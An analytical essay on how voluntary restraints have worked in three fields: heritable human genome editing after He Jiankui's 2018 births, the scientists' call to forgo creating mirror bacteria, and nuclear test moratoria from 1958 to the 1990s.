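Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an egg, a sperm or an early embryo that develops into a child. The child carries the change in most or all of its cells and can pass it on to later generations. A fertility clinic can pay for this work out of patients' fees, so it does not need a government grant. In countries without a law against it, the main restraint was a common view among scientists that nobody should try it yet. One scientist tried it in 2018 despite this view.

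### Where scientists drew the line

The professional norm against heritable genome editing is older than the technique. In the mid-1980s NIH's recombinant DNA advisory committee announced that it would not, for the time being, consider proposals to alter the germline (the eggs, sperm and embryos that carry DNA to the next generation). *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Walters, Cook-Deegan and Adashi, 2021) traces how the committee's wording changed up to 2019, when NIH abolished the committee. At first the refusal meant giving up little, because nobody had a precise way to edit an embryo. CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, provided one after 2012.

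In March 2015, amid rumours that Chinese researchers had already edited human embryos, two groups published competing calls for restraint. The lead author of the first, in *Nature*, was Edward Lanphier, who ran a gene-editing company and chaired the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, a trade group. He and his colleagues asked scientists not to modify human reproductive cells, even in the laboratory. Companies like his edit somatic cells, whose DNA patients do not pass on, and the group feared that public anger about embryos would damage that work.

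A week later eighteen scientists, lawyers and ethicists replied in *Science* with a narrower request. They discouraged only clinical use, meaning edits to embryos that would become children, and wanted laboratory research to continue. The signatories included Paul Berg and David Baltimore, who had helped organise Asilomar, and Jennifer Doudna, one of the inventors of CRISPR editing. Another signatory, Hank Greely of Stanford Law School, thought the process might qualify as a third Asilomar.

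The narrower moratorium, which ruled out pregnancies but allowed embryo research, prevailed. *Ethical considerations of gene editing and genetic selection* reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a moratorium on germline editing the same year, but *Genome Editing in Medicine* describes groups publishing one study on human embryos after another. Pregnancy was an unusually clear boundary, and researchers could study the risks of editing without crossing it. But their research also made it easier to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

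In December 2015 the American, British and Chinese academies held an international summit in Washington. According to *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?*, the organising committee concluded that clinical use of heritable genome editing would be "irresponsible" until scientists knew more about its safety and effectiveness and there was "broad societal consensus" in favour. Experiments can address safety and effectiveness, but nobody had said how to measure societal consensus or who would decide that it had been reached.

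A 2017 report from the US National Academies then listed conditions under which clinical trials might be acceptable, including a compelling medical reason, no reasonable alternative, published preclinical evidence and strict oversight. The report neither urged anyone to proceed nor called for a moratorium, according to *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*. The German Ethics Council saw a subtle change, from forbidding the practice while its risks were unknown to permitting it once they were known. That reading seems fair. Both positions ruled out a pregnancy in 2017, but a list of criteria makes it easier for an ambitious scientist to decide that his own project qualifies.

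### The births in China

He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, recruited couples in which the man had HIV. He used CRISPR on their embryos to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein through which the virus enters cells. The medical case was weak, because clinics could already prevent a father from passing HIV to his child by washing the sperm.

Cohen (2019) reports in *New call to ban gene-edited babies divides biologists* that at least half a dozen scientists knew that He Jiankui planned to implant edited embryos or had already done so, and kept quiet at his request. One was Craig Mello, an American Nobel laureate who advised one of He Jiankui's companies. Emails obtained by the Associated Press show that Mello learned in April 2018 of a pregnancy. Mello objected that the project put the child's health at risk, and asked not to be told more.

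According to the state news agency Xinhua, a Chinese court later found that He Jiankui and two colleagues had forged ethics approval and sent other men to take blood tests in place of the fathers. The fathers had HIV, and Chinese rules barred people with HIV from fertility treatment.

*MIT Technology Review* broke the story on 25 November 2018 by reporting on documents in a Chinese register of clinical trials. The Associated Press, which He Jiankui had told in advance, then reported that edited twin girls had already been born, and He released videos he had prepared. He wanted credit for the work, so he would have made it public anyway, at a time he chose. By then, about seven months after Mello heard of the pregnancy, it was too late for any punishment to prevent the births.

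The second international summit opened in Hong Kong two days later. The organisers condemned the experiment but rejected calls for a moratorium (Michigan Public, 2018). In an editorial that December, the leaders of two American academies and the Chinese academy asked for criteria under which heritable editing would be permissible. They wrote of "broad scientific consensus", and The Hastings Center published a complaint that they had dropped the summit's commitment to societal consensus. The change meant that fewer people had to agree before the restraint could end.

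He Jiankui lost his funding and his laboratory, and journals would not publish his work. In December 2019 the court sentenced him to three years in prison for illegal medical practice and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000. The case also revealed the birth of a third edited child, according to Scientific American. Doudna doubted that he had foreseen any of this, and argued in Scientific American's *Scientists Call for a Moratorium on Editing Inherited Genes* that scientists needed to know the consequences in advance. A penalty cannot deter a first offender who does not expect it, though it may deter the next one.

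In June 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced that he also planned to implant edited embryos. He first planned to edit the gene CCR5, then switched to a gene linked to inherited deafness, according to Discover's *NIH Director on Human Gene Editing*. Unlike He Jiankui, he announced his plans before acting, which gave others time to object. Russia's health ministry called clinical use premature, and there is no public record that he went ahead.

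### The 2019 call for a fixed term

In March 2019 Eric Lander, the president of the Broad Institute, a genetics research centre in Massachusetts, and 17 other scientists and ethicists from seven countries called in *Nature* for an explicit moratorium on clinical use. Governments would pledge not to allow it for a fixed period, perhaps five years. Each country could then choose its own course, but before permitting a particular edit it would have to give public notice, join an open international assessment of whether the edit was justified, and establish that its own people broadly supported it.

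Berg signed, as did Emmanuelle Charpentier, Doudna's partner in developing CRISPR. The director of NIH endorsed the call and said that this was the US government's position, according to the Los Angeles Times (2019). The pledge was to be voluntary, and Lander told Cohen that countries could enforce it only through "international opprobrium".

Several critics thought the proposal redundant. George Church, a Harvard geneticist, said that existing laws in the United States, China and elsewhere were already stricter. Baltimore agreed that nobody should edit embryos to start pregnancies yet, but saw no need for the word "moratorium" and called the argument semantic. Lander conceded that something like a moratorium already existed. He wanted countries to admit it and decide how it should end.

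George Daley, the dean of Harvard Medical School, asked who would decide when to lift a moratorium and worried that the call for one would encourage harsher laws, according to WHYY's *Call for global moratorium on creating gene-edited babies*. Doudna feared that a moratorium would drive scientists into hiding. Lander's group had partly answered Daley's question by proposing a moratorium with a fixed term, after which each country would decide for itself. Marcy Darnovsky of the Center for Genetics and Society supported the group's goals but wanted a permanent ban. Herzog and Parson would expect trouble from such an alliance, because no safety evidence could satisfy those who want a permanent ban.

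The most damaging objection to a moratorium was that it would not have stopped He Jiankui, who acted secretly and against a clear consensus. BioNews' *Call for temporary ban on heritable genome editing in humans* quotes critics who made this point. Jin-Soo Kim, a South Korean scientist who had helped organise the Hong Kong summit, thought a full investigation and proper punishment would do more good.

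A moratorium probably would not have stopped He Jiankui himself, but it might have changed what his confidants did. Calling work "irresponsible" treats it as poor judgement, which a colleague can regret in private. A scientist who hears that someone is about to break an agreed moratorium has a clearer reason to report it, provided there is somewhere to report it to. *Nature*'s editorial suggested a way for researchers to flag dangerous work. Berg called the earlier statements "clucking" in Science News Explores' *Some scientists ask for ban on the gene editing of babies*, and said that scientists should have asked for a moratorium outright.

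Governments never collectively made the pledge. The American academies and the Royal Society instead set up a commission to write criteria for clinical use, as they explained in the National Academies' *Statement on Call for Moratorium on and International Governance Framework* (2019). The commission's 2020 report found a basic obstacle to any safety test. CRISPR may edit some cells of an embryo and miss others, and a clinic can remove only a few for testing without destroying the embryo. The commission found it hard to imagine a method that could confirm every cell was correct. In 2023 the organisers of a third summit, in London, still considered the evidence of safety and the public debate incomplete.

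### Laws, licences and reputations

National laws now provide much of the enforcement that the professional norm lacked. In a 2020 survey of 106 countries, Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 96 had relevant policies and that 75 of these prohibited using an edited embryo to start a pregnancy. Five of the 75 allowed exceptions. The survey found no such prohibition in the other 31 countries, though no country expressly permitted the practice. Two of the researchers worked for the Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns against heritable editing. The count includes guidelines and treaties as well as laws, so not every prohibition carries a penalty.

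China had only ministry rules on heritable genome editing in 2018, so prosecutors relied on the general offence of practising medicine illegally. Since March 2021 its criminal code has specifically prohibited implanting edited embryos, with a maximum sentence of seven years.

The United States has no such crime. Anyone who wants to test a new drug or biological product on people must apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and may begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. Since 2015 Congress has added a rider to the agency's annual spending law that prevents this process from starting for heritable embryo editing. The fiscal 2027 version, in a bill before Congress, bars the FDA from using its funds even to acknowledge an application for research in which someone deliberately creates or modifies a human embryo to include a heritable change. The law treats any such application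 as never received, so the 30 days never begin. The House passed the bill on 4 June 2026, as Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues (2026) report in *Riders on the Storm Part 1*.

The rider lapses unless Congress renews it. In 2019 Sanford Bishop, who managed the spending bill in the House, left it out. He agreed to restore it in June after hearing from colleagues, as a safeguard until the responsible committees wrote something better, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers put funding ban on human embryo gene editing research* (2019). Congress is still using this stopgap seven years later. Nita Lowey, who chaired the full committee, complained that the rider amounted to a blanket denial regardless of a case's merits. It also blocks mitochondrial replacement, the treatment that German law may have banned by accident.

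Patent holders impose another limit. The Broad Institute's written licences for its CRISPR technologies prohibit germline use, according to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026). That could matter to a company hoping to sell the procedure openly, though it would not have stopped He Jiankui.

Reputation still counts among academics. In a 2026 article that the Center for Genetics and Society excerpted, a journalist in Boston wrote of scientists who privately favour embryo editing but are mostly too timid to say so. The journalist had no doubt that they remembered what happened to He Jiankui. Their silence makes support for the norm look more unanimous than it is. If a few respected scientists spoke first, others might follow quickly.

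### The companies and the ten-year call

In May 2025 the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy, the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing. They estimated that fully understanding the risks would take much longer than a decade, so ten years was a minimum, and the end of that period would not by itself show that the procedure was safe.

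The organisations represent people who treat patients with somatic therapies, as Lanphier's group did in 2015. Such therapies routinely cost millions of dollars per patient, whereas one entrepreneur has estimated that editing an embryo could cost a few thousand. Most of the organisations' members would give up little by renouncing embryo editing, and another scandal could do them great harm. Their support is useful evidence of professional opinion, but it did not bind the people most tempted to edit embryos.

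Those people were starting companies. Lucas Harrington, a co-founder of Preventive, told NPR (2025) that the field had avoided the subject because it was too controversial, while the tools had improved dramatically. The table lists what four American companies said they would do and their status in 2026.

| Company | Stated aims and limits | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive | Correct severe inherited diseases; publish its preclinical research; no current plans to implant an embryo | Active |
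| Manhattan Genomics | Prevent inherited disease; persuade Congress to revise the rider | Closed |
| Origin Genomics | Correct severe inherited diseases; work only in the United States, under independent ethics review | Active, testing its method on cells |
| Bootstrap Bio | Prevent disease, and eventually offer genes for height and intelligence | Closed in late 2025 |

Preventive had raised about $30 million, and its backers included Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, according to *Altman and Armstrong back embryo editing startup Preventive* (Particle News). Judging by a *WIRED* report excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, the two closures had more to do with money and quarrels than with the norm. Cathy Tie, a co-founder of Manhattan Genomics, started Origin Genomics in March 2026. In May, *The start-ups dreaming of creating genetically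 modified babies* (Piquard, 2026) described Preventive and Origin as the remaining contenders. Origin was still working with cells in September, when *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) profiled it.

None of these limits binds a company that changes its mind. According to Undark, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Preventive was considering experiments in the United Arab Emirates. Bootstrap's co-founder had talked about testing gene editing on adults in Próspera, a lightly regulated zone in Honduras. Max Berry, who co-founded another company, told a 2025 meeting in Berkeley that a well-funded group could probably implant edited embryos abroad within 12 to 24 months. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* reports that Tie has suggested getting around the federal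 barrier through state "Right to Try" laws, which give some patients access to unapproved treatments. That legal theory is untested, and the Center firmly opposes her.

How much the companies lose by waiting depends on what they want to sell. Most couples at risk of passing on a disease can have their embryos screened and choose a healthy one. Editing adds an option mainly for couples whose embryos would all inherit the disease. A 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders estimated that fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States are to such couples. The 2020 commission estimated that up to 200 couples in India might be certain to pass on beta thalassemia, a blood disorder, and that sickle cell disease might put thousands in sub-Saharan Africa in the same position. Waiting hurts these families, but they are a small market for investors.

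Enhancement would be a much larger market. Berry argued in Berkeley that embryo editing had no real benefit against disease, and that most people in the room wanted smarter children. Experts doubt that editing could do much for intelligence, which depends on many genes and on upbringing. But parents might pay for a procedure that does not work, so the temptation to sell it may remain.

### Whether the breach weakened the norm

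Advances in gene editing explain the timing of recent commercial interest in editing embryos better than the 2018 births do. If the births had broken the norm, imitators should have appeared soon afterwards, but after Rebrikov almost nobody did for years. Aleksei Mikhalchenko, a biologist who had worked on embryo editing for six years, told Undark he saw no sign that anyone wanted to take it to the clinic until several companies emerged in 2025. By then researchers had developed base and prime editing, which change DNA without cutting through both strands and so cause fewer errors, and doctors had treated a baby with a CRISPR therapy made for him alone.

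Some people took the twins' births, and the lack of any reported health problems, as a demonstration that the procedure is safe, according to Scientific American. This is poor evidence, because there are only three children, the oldest are eight, and a lack of reported problems is no substitute for a published medical examination. But the argument may persuade parents and investors, and supporters of editing can make it only because someone broke the norm.

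On balance, the breach strengthened the restraint, mainly because a state punished the offender and then wrote a specific law. Scientists' condemnation alone would have had less effect, since several of them had known and said nothing. The case should deter academics most, because they need grants, colleagues and journals. It is less of a deterrent to a privately funded company that can choose to work in a country without a prohibition.

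The apparent compliance since 2018 is also weaker evidence for the norm than it looks. Few patients needed the procedure, it was not reliable enough to sell, and an edited child looks like any other. The world learned about the twins because He Jiankui wanted to be famous, whereas a clinic that promised its customers privacy would have reason to keep such births secret.

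## Mirror bacteria, restraint before the capability exists

Mirror bacteria are hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules. Scientists, including several who had hoped to make them, called for restraint at least a decade before anyone could do so. By contrast, when scientists called for a moratorium on editing embryos, researchers already had a working technique and clinics had patients who might pay for it.

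### Why reversed molecules could be dangerous

Many molecules exist in two forms that mirror each other like a pair of hands. Both forms contain the same atoms joined in the same order, but neither can be rotated to match the other. Living things generally use only one form of each molecule, building their DNA from right-handed sugars and their proteins from left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. It could not evolve from existing life because all these molecules would have to reverse at once.

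A mirror bacterium would look unremarkable alone in a laboratory dish but would be dangerous when it met other organisms, according to Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*. Immune systems recognise bacteria through receptors that fit particular molecules, and a reversed molecule fits badly, like a left hand in a right glove. Without that initial recognition, the slower defences that produce antibodies might never start. Cooper and Sweere point to two inherited disorders that each disable part of this process and kill at least 40 percent of patients despite aggressive treatment. A mirror bacterium would probably evade more of the immune system than either disorder disables. It would not need toxins to do harm, because it could keep growing. Other animals, and plants, rely on similar recognition to detect bacteria.

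Outside the body, the viruses that kill most bacteria could not reproduce in a mirror bacterium, and the single-celled predators that eat bacteria could not digest it. It would have trouble feeding because most natural sugars would have the wrong handedness, but it could grow slowly on nutrients that have no handedness.

Much of this is uncertain. The American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) notes that some immune defences depend less on handedness and might still respond to mirror bacteria. Nobody knows whether the immune cells that swallow bacteria could take in and kill a mirror bacterium.

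### The call of December 2024

Biologists once thought mirror organisms would be safe because they would be separate from the rest of life. In *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*, Lean, Vincent and colleagues (2026) recall the enthusiasm of *Regenesis*, in which the geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis imagined an industrial biology that could neither infect other life nor catch its diseases. In February 2019 some 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest bold projects for the US National Science Foundation, and chose mirror bacteria as a strong candidate, according to Stephen Ornes's article *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. A participant in a similar workshop recalled in The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* that none of the 80 or 90 synthetic-cell researchers there thought mirror bacteria were a bad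 idea. The foundation awarded a $3 million grant in 2019 for work towards mirror cells.

Also in 2019, the charitable funder Open Philanthropy began paying Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to study biosecurity questions, including mirror life, as Ornes reports. Esvelt and Church were among the 38 scientists from ten countries who published a warning in *Science* in December 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that most of them had been sceptical of the danger at first, but that they could not rule out mirror bacteria causing lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

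They recommended banning research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, even ones engineered to be unable to survive outside a laboratory, and asked funders to make clear that they would not support it. They also wanted to stop anyone from producing a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, and suggested that governments consider monitoring purchases of certain raw materials. They asked for no new limits on making individual mirror molecules for research or medicine, and wanted most work on ordinary synthetic cells to continue. Under their recommendations, researchers could also study detection and treatments, provided they built neither mirror bacteria nor the key components.

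Some signatories were giving up their own ambitions, among them the biochemists Kate Adamala and Michael Kay, according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*. It also reports that recipients of the 2019 grant were among the authors. Two signatories wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. Ireland's *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* still reported no group known to be working on it in July 2026.

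### The response in 2025 and 2026

Scientists, funders and policymakers met at Asilomar in February 2025, fifty years after the gene-splicing conference there. Nearly 100 of them signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly showed it posed no severe risk. More than 150 experts met at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June, and others met in Manchester in September. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards* reports that Germany's biosafety commission endorsed the 2024 recommendations in September. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells. ECOticias reports that two American funders, Renaissance Philanthropy and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, have ruled out paying for research intended to produce mirror organisms.

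The US National Academies' *Supporting Responsible Innovation of Synthetic Cells* (2026) was more reserved. It described the main issue as "uncertainty rather than demonstrated hazard" and favoured cautious research in stages, with oversight that could adapt. But it also concluded that policy discussions might need to begin before the technology was feasible. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* likewise called for international guardrails well in advance.

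*A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein 2026), published by the research organisation RAND in November 2026, estimated that scientists might be able to create mirror life in ten to 30 years. The 2024 signatories gave the same range, but the guide does not independently confirm it, because one signatory, Matthew Nicotra, is also one of the guide's five authors. Other guesses vary more widely. A leading researcher at a Japanese meeting in 2025 thought even a century might not be enough.

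Eleven of the 38 scientists also advise the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit founded to continue the discussion. The fund helped arrange several of the meetings and asked the National Academies to hold a workshop. Cooper signed the 2024 article, and Sweere works for the fund. Because of this overlap, the many meetings and papers represent fewer separate judgements than they seem to, though that doesn't make the scientists' biology wrong.

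### Why waiting costs little

Nobody sells a mirror bacterium or is close to making one. *Risks of mirror bacteria*, a statement from the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics laboratory with several signatories, describes interest in them as "currently academic". Chemists can already make mirror molecules that might be useful in medicine without a mirror organism. Making a mirror bacterium would take at least a decade of heavy investment.

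A laboratory that ignored the call would therefore commit resources now for a distant reward. With a discount factor of 0.9 a year, a prize ten years away is worth about a third of its value today, and one 30 years away about 4 percent. The laboratory would meanwhile risk its reputation and its grants. Gene-splicing researchers in 1974, by contrast, put off experiments they could have done that summer. A scientist who gives up on mirror bacteria can also keep working on mirror molecules or ordinary synthetic cells, so giving them up may hardly change the laboratory's daily work.

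The main argument for acting early is that lawmakers could still set limits without having to overcome an industry with a lot to lose. John Glass of the Venter Institute told Noema, in *The Doomsday Organism*, that he could imagine a drug company one day promising to build safe, contained mirror life and asking the public to trust it. Such a company would have investors, employees and perhaps patients on its side.

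But with no interested parties, there are also few people to defend the benefits. *Mirror life at the crossroads* (Fujiwara, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) reports on two Japanese symposia held in 2025, where participants compared the debate with the one over genetic modification. Researchers had pressed governments to let genetic modification advance despite public hostility. With mirror life, the scientists themselves want limits, so neither citizens nor governments are likely to demand that the work go ahead. Participants warned that rules are hard to remove once they exist. Wataru Aoki, a biotechnologist at the University of Osaka, argued that people can easily imagine a technology's risks but come to understand its benefits only as it develops. This is a fair objection to a permanent law and a good reason to schedule a review of any law.

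At the same symposium, the artist Ai Hasegawa recalled the March 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause on giant AI experiments, after which development intensified. AI companies already had products and competitors when the letter came out.

### Where the line should fall

Almost everyone in the debate distinguishes between making a single mirror protein and making a living mirror bacterium, but they disagree about the steps in between. Mirror molecules are attractive as medicines because the body breaks them down slowly and the immune system tends to ignore them. Research on ordinary synthetic cells could teach biologists how life works. But progress in both fields could make a mirror bacterium easier to build, even if nobody in either field intends to build one.

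A late stopping point would protect more useful research, but anyone who crossed it would have less work left to finish, so others would have less time to respond. An earlier one would allow more time but restrict chemists who have no interest in making organisms. Adamala and colleagues proposed drawing the line at the complete genome and the full set of proteins. At the workshop described in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the molecular biologist Andrew Ellington suggested that the line might have to come earlier, at a mirror ribosome, the structure that makes a cell's proteins. Other participants thought that large technical obstacles might remain even after that. Daisuke Kiga, a synthetic biologist at Waseda University, would allow fragile artificial cells but control the supply of mirror genes, since a scheme for monitoring orders of ordinary genes already exists.

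Researchers' own interests already affect how they view restraint. When the Japanese participants discussed red lines, most resisted the idea once they imagined their own research crossing one. The chief scientist of a biotechnology company said that if someone developed a mirror-image system for making proteins outside cells, companies would probably sell it as long as there was demand, though perhaps only to authorised customers. Holding back from some of the earlier steps could therefore mean giving up a product, while almost nothing would be lost by not making the organism itself.

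### The dissenters and the reply

Ellington told Scientific American, in *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, that a mirror bacterium would be at "a gross competitive disadvantage" and would not survive well. He also doubted the value of raising the alarm so early. Chikara Furusawa, who studies microbial evolution at RIKEN and the University of Tokyo, considered the global threat relatively low because a mirror bacterium would be short of food and could not adapt by picking up useful genes from natural bacteria. A theoretical physicist at one of the symposia guessed that a single escaped organism would have almost no chance of surviving.

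Cooper and Sweere accept that mirror bacteria would probably grow slowly and that many would die out on arrival. But they argue that a slow-growing population still expands if almost nothing kills it, and that people could probably never remove one that had become established, so each new release would add to the risk. Furusawa's argument also relies partly on a bacterium that cannot make certain essential compounds, so it is less reassuring about a hardier one.

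The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Mirror bacteria could be very unlikely to survive and still pose a serious danger if the damage would be global and permanent. One expert told Cara (2026), in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, that the threat deserved no concern because nobody had come close to making mirror life. That is an argument about urgency, and it gives no reason to start making mirror life.

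Others object more to the proposed limits than to the estimate of risk. At the meeting of Japan's society for cell synthesis research, most participants saw no problem with creating mirror entities that scientists could control, such as fragile artificial cells. Fujiwara and colleagues concede that this may reflect who attended. They also quote Ting Zhu, a leading maker of mirror-image molecules, who called in *Nature* for careful attention to the scientific facts known so far. Yoshihiro Shimizu, who had seen mirror life as one of his field's goals, wanted research to proceed if containment could guarantee safety.

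Adamala and colleagues argue that no containment method can guarantee safety. Accidents happen even in high-security laboratories, and once someone had published a way to make a contained mirror bacterium, others could make one without the safeguards. This is a strong argument against building the organism but a much weaker one against the underlying chemistry, so it matters a great deal where the line between them is drawn.

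### Evidence that could lift the restraint

The 2024 authors would reconsider if compelling evidence showed that mirror life was not extraordinarily dangerous. Critics could object that nobody can get such evidence without breaking the moratorium. Notes from a British government meeting in January 2025 record the view that many of the risks will remain unclear unless someone creates mirror life. Cooper and Sweere think researchers can learn a good deal indirectly, for example by testing existing mirror molecules on immune systems. Researchers can also observe how ordinary bacteria cope with mirror nutrients, which is the reverse of the mismatch mirror bacteria would face with ordinary nutrients.

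Such experiments could raise or lower estimates of the danger, but they probably could not prove that a living mirror bacterium would be safe. The condition therefore works almost like a ban, although JCVI quotes its founder, Craig Venter, as asking for a halt only until scientists better understood the risks.

### A promise nobody can yet break

Nobody is known to have broken the restraint, but that is poor evidence of its strength because nobody can make mirror bacteria yet. It is more impressive that scientists abandoned a goal that had excited them, and that they had public money to pursue, without an accident, a scandal or a law to force them. Unlike the influenza researchers of 2012, they stopped because they found an argument convincing, although the goal was distant and they might never have achieved it.

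The agreement is shallow today by the measure Downs and colleagues use, because hardly anyone would be building mirror bacteria this year without it. It may become deeper. The technical report published with the 2024 article warned that ordinary, well-intentioned research would probably lead to mirror life eventually if nobody raised serious concerns. In March 2026 the UN board concluded that continued progress could make mirror life cheaper and simpler to create, and so widen the range of people who might try. Some of them will not have signed the agreement.

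So far there are few ways to catch or punish anyone who ignores the calls for restraint. The British meeting called for new methods of detecting mirror life, and the monitoring of raw materials is still only a proposal. A foundation can withhold only its own funding. Glass and other signatories therefore want laws as well as promises. The first test may come before anyone can build a mirror bacterium, when a company has a profitable use for one of the components that, according to the 2024 paper, nobody should make.

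## Nuclear test moratoria between rivals who watch each other

Nuclear powers have twice stopped testing weapons that they knew how to build and wanted to improve. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union paused testing in late 1958, and the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961. A second halt began in the early 1990s and still holds among the major powers, although the United States and Russia both threatened to end it in late 2025. A nuclear testing moratorium is easier to break than one on mirror bacteria, which nobody can yet make, because a nuclear power can resume testing as soon as it has prepared a shaft.

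### The pause that lost its terms

Between 1953 and 1958 the three powers set off 231 nuclear explosions in the atmosphere (Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*), and people around the world came to fear the fallout. President Eisenhower told his advisers in 1954 that accepting a moratorium could put the Russians "on the spot", but the Atomic Energy Commission and the Pentagon wanted to keep testing to preserve the American lead. In March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of tests, announced that it would stop testing, which put pressure on Washington to do the same.

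Scientists from both sides met in Geneva that summer to work out whether they could detect secret tests. They concluded that 170 control posts could detect atmospheric explosions as small as one kiloton (the force of 1,000 tonnes of TNT) and 90 percent of underground explosions as small as five kilotons. They did not settle who would staff the posts or who could order an inspection after a suspicious signal.

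The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for one year if the other two powers did the same, with talks on a permanent ban to begin on 31 October. This was a bargaining moratorium in Herzog and Parson's sense. All three powers rushed to carry out final tests in September and October, and the Soviet Union conducted two more in the first days of November. Eisenhower responded that the United States was no longer obliged to pause its tests but would continue to do so for the time being.

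The talks stalled over verification. The Americans wanted inspectors to visit the site of any event that might have been a test, while the Soviets wanted a veto over inspections and wanted monitoring posts to be staffed mainly by the host country. New American data then suggested that underground tests were much harder to tell from earthquakes than the Geneva scientists had thought. The data were misleading, but they strengthened the opponents of a ban. In a December 1959 telegram listed in the US State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament*, the weapons physicist Harold Brown said that foolproof detection was impossible and that the United States should resume testing.

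Eisenhower had already extended the one-year pause to the end of 1959. On 29 December he announced, in his *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959), that it would expire two days later. The United States considered itself free to test and promised only to announce any resumption in advance. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had said that his country would not test unless the Western powers did so first. From January 1960 the pause therefore rested on these two promises and had no agreed duration.

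Eisenhower also said that laboratory experiments would continue. Among them, Los Alamos soon ran a few dozen secret "hydronuclear" experiments, in which a weapon's core briefly sustained a chain reaction but released much less energy than the conventional explosive around it. No outsider could have detected them, and American officials did not count them as weapons tests. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty forbids such experiments.

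France never joined the pause, because it was unwilling to give up a weapon that three other countries already had. It tested its first nuclear weapon in the Algerian Sahara on 13 February 1960 and had tested three more by April 1961. Soviet diplomats complained that France could test on behalf of its NATO allies, and warned in 1961 that further French explosions might force the Soviet Union to resume testing.

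The negotiators came close to a deal in the spring of 1960. Their draft would have banned all tests except small underground ones and placed a moratorium on those. They left their leaders to settle the number of inspections and the length of the moratorium at a summit in Paris. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, and the chance of an agreement disappeared.

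In July 1961 Khrushchev told his weapons scientists to prepare for new tests that autumn. The Soviet Union and the United States were in a crisis over West Berlin, and the Soviet military was pressing him to resume testing, just as the Pentagon was pressing President Kennedy. The Soviet government announced at the end of August that it would resume, and tested on 1 September. It set off more than 50 explosions in a little over two months, including one of about 50 megatons that is still the largest in history.

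Kennedy resumed underground tests in mid-September but did not test in the atmosphere until the following April, almost eight months after the Soviet breach. The Americans had learned of the breach at once, but they took that long partly because they had not prepared. A party that prepares in secret can delay its rivals' response even if it breaks the moratorium openly.

The French tests gave the Soviet Union an argument for resuming its own, but they probably did not cause the moratorium to collapse. Khrushchev decided to resume testing almost a year and a half after the first French test, and the Berlin crisis and the demands of his generals explain the timing better. Inspectors would not have prevented the resumption, because he made no attempt to hide the explosions. But the quarrel over inspection had already blocked the treaty that was supposed to replace the moratorium.

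The dispute over inspections also shaped the 1963 test ban. By late 1962 Khrushchev would accept two or three inspections a year, and Kennedy had lowered his demand from 20 to perhaps five or six. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". In August 1963 the three powers banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, where they could detect each other's explosions from a distance, but they continued testing underground. Stigler expected cartels with weak policing to limit their agreements in the same way.

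### A pause that nobody joined

Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, stopped Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the Hiroshima bombing, and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused because it wanted to keep developing and checking its weapons and did not think it could verify a ban. Gorbachev's threat to resume testing did not persuade the administration, which valued its own tests more than Soviet restraint. The United States set off more than 20 nuclear explosions while Gorbachev repeatedly extended his pause, which he ended in February 1987.

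The episode did improve verification. In 1986 the Soviet Academy of Sciences let American seismologists from a private group set up instruments near the main test site in Kazakhstan, and in 1988 the two governments measured explosions at each other's sites. Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* recounts that American officials had long accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the 150-kiloton limit in a 1974 treaty, and that these accusations kept the treaty stuck in the Senate. Much of the suspicion arose because seismic waves travel more efficiently through the rock under the Soviet site than under Nevada, so a Soviet explosion looked larger than an American one of the same size.

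### How testing stopped in the 1990s

Gorbachev announced another pause in October 1991, and Russia kept to it after the Soviet Union dissolved that December. By then Kazakhstan had closed the main Soviet test site. France suspended its own tests in April 1992. President George H. W. Bush wanted to continue testing, but Congress added a testing halt to an energy and water spending bill, which he signed that October, a few days after the last American test.

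The law stopped all American tests for nine months. It then allowed up to 15 more before the end of September 1996, mainly to check safety, and prohibited tests after that unless another country carried one out. President Clinton carried out none of the 15. Britain had been testing in Nevada, so the law stopped its programme too. No treaty required the halt, so it was voluntary between states, but legislators had imposed it on an unwilling American president.

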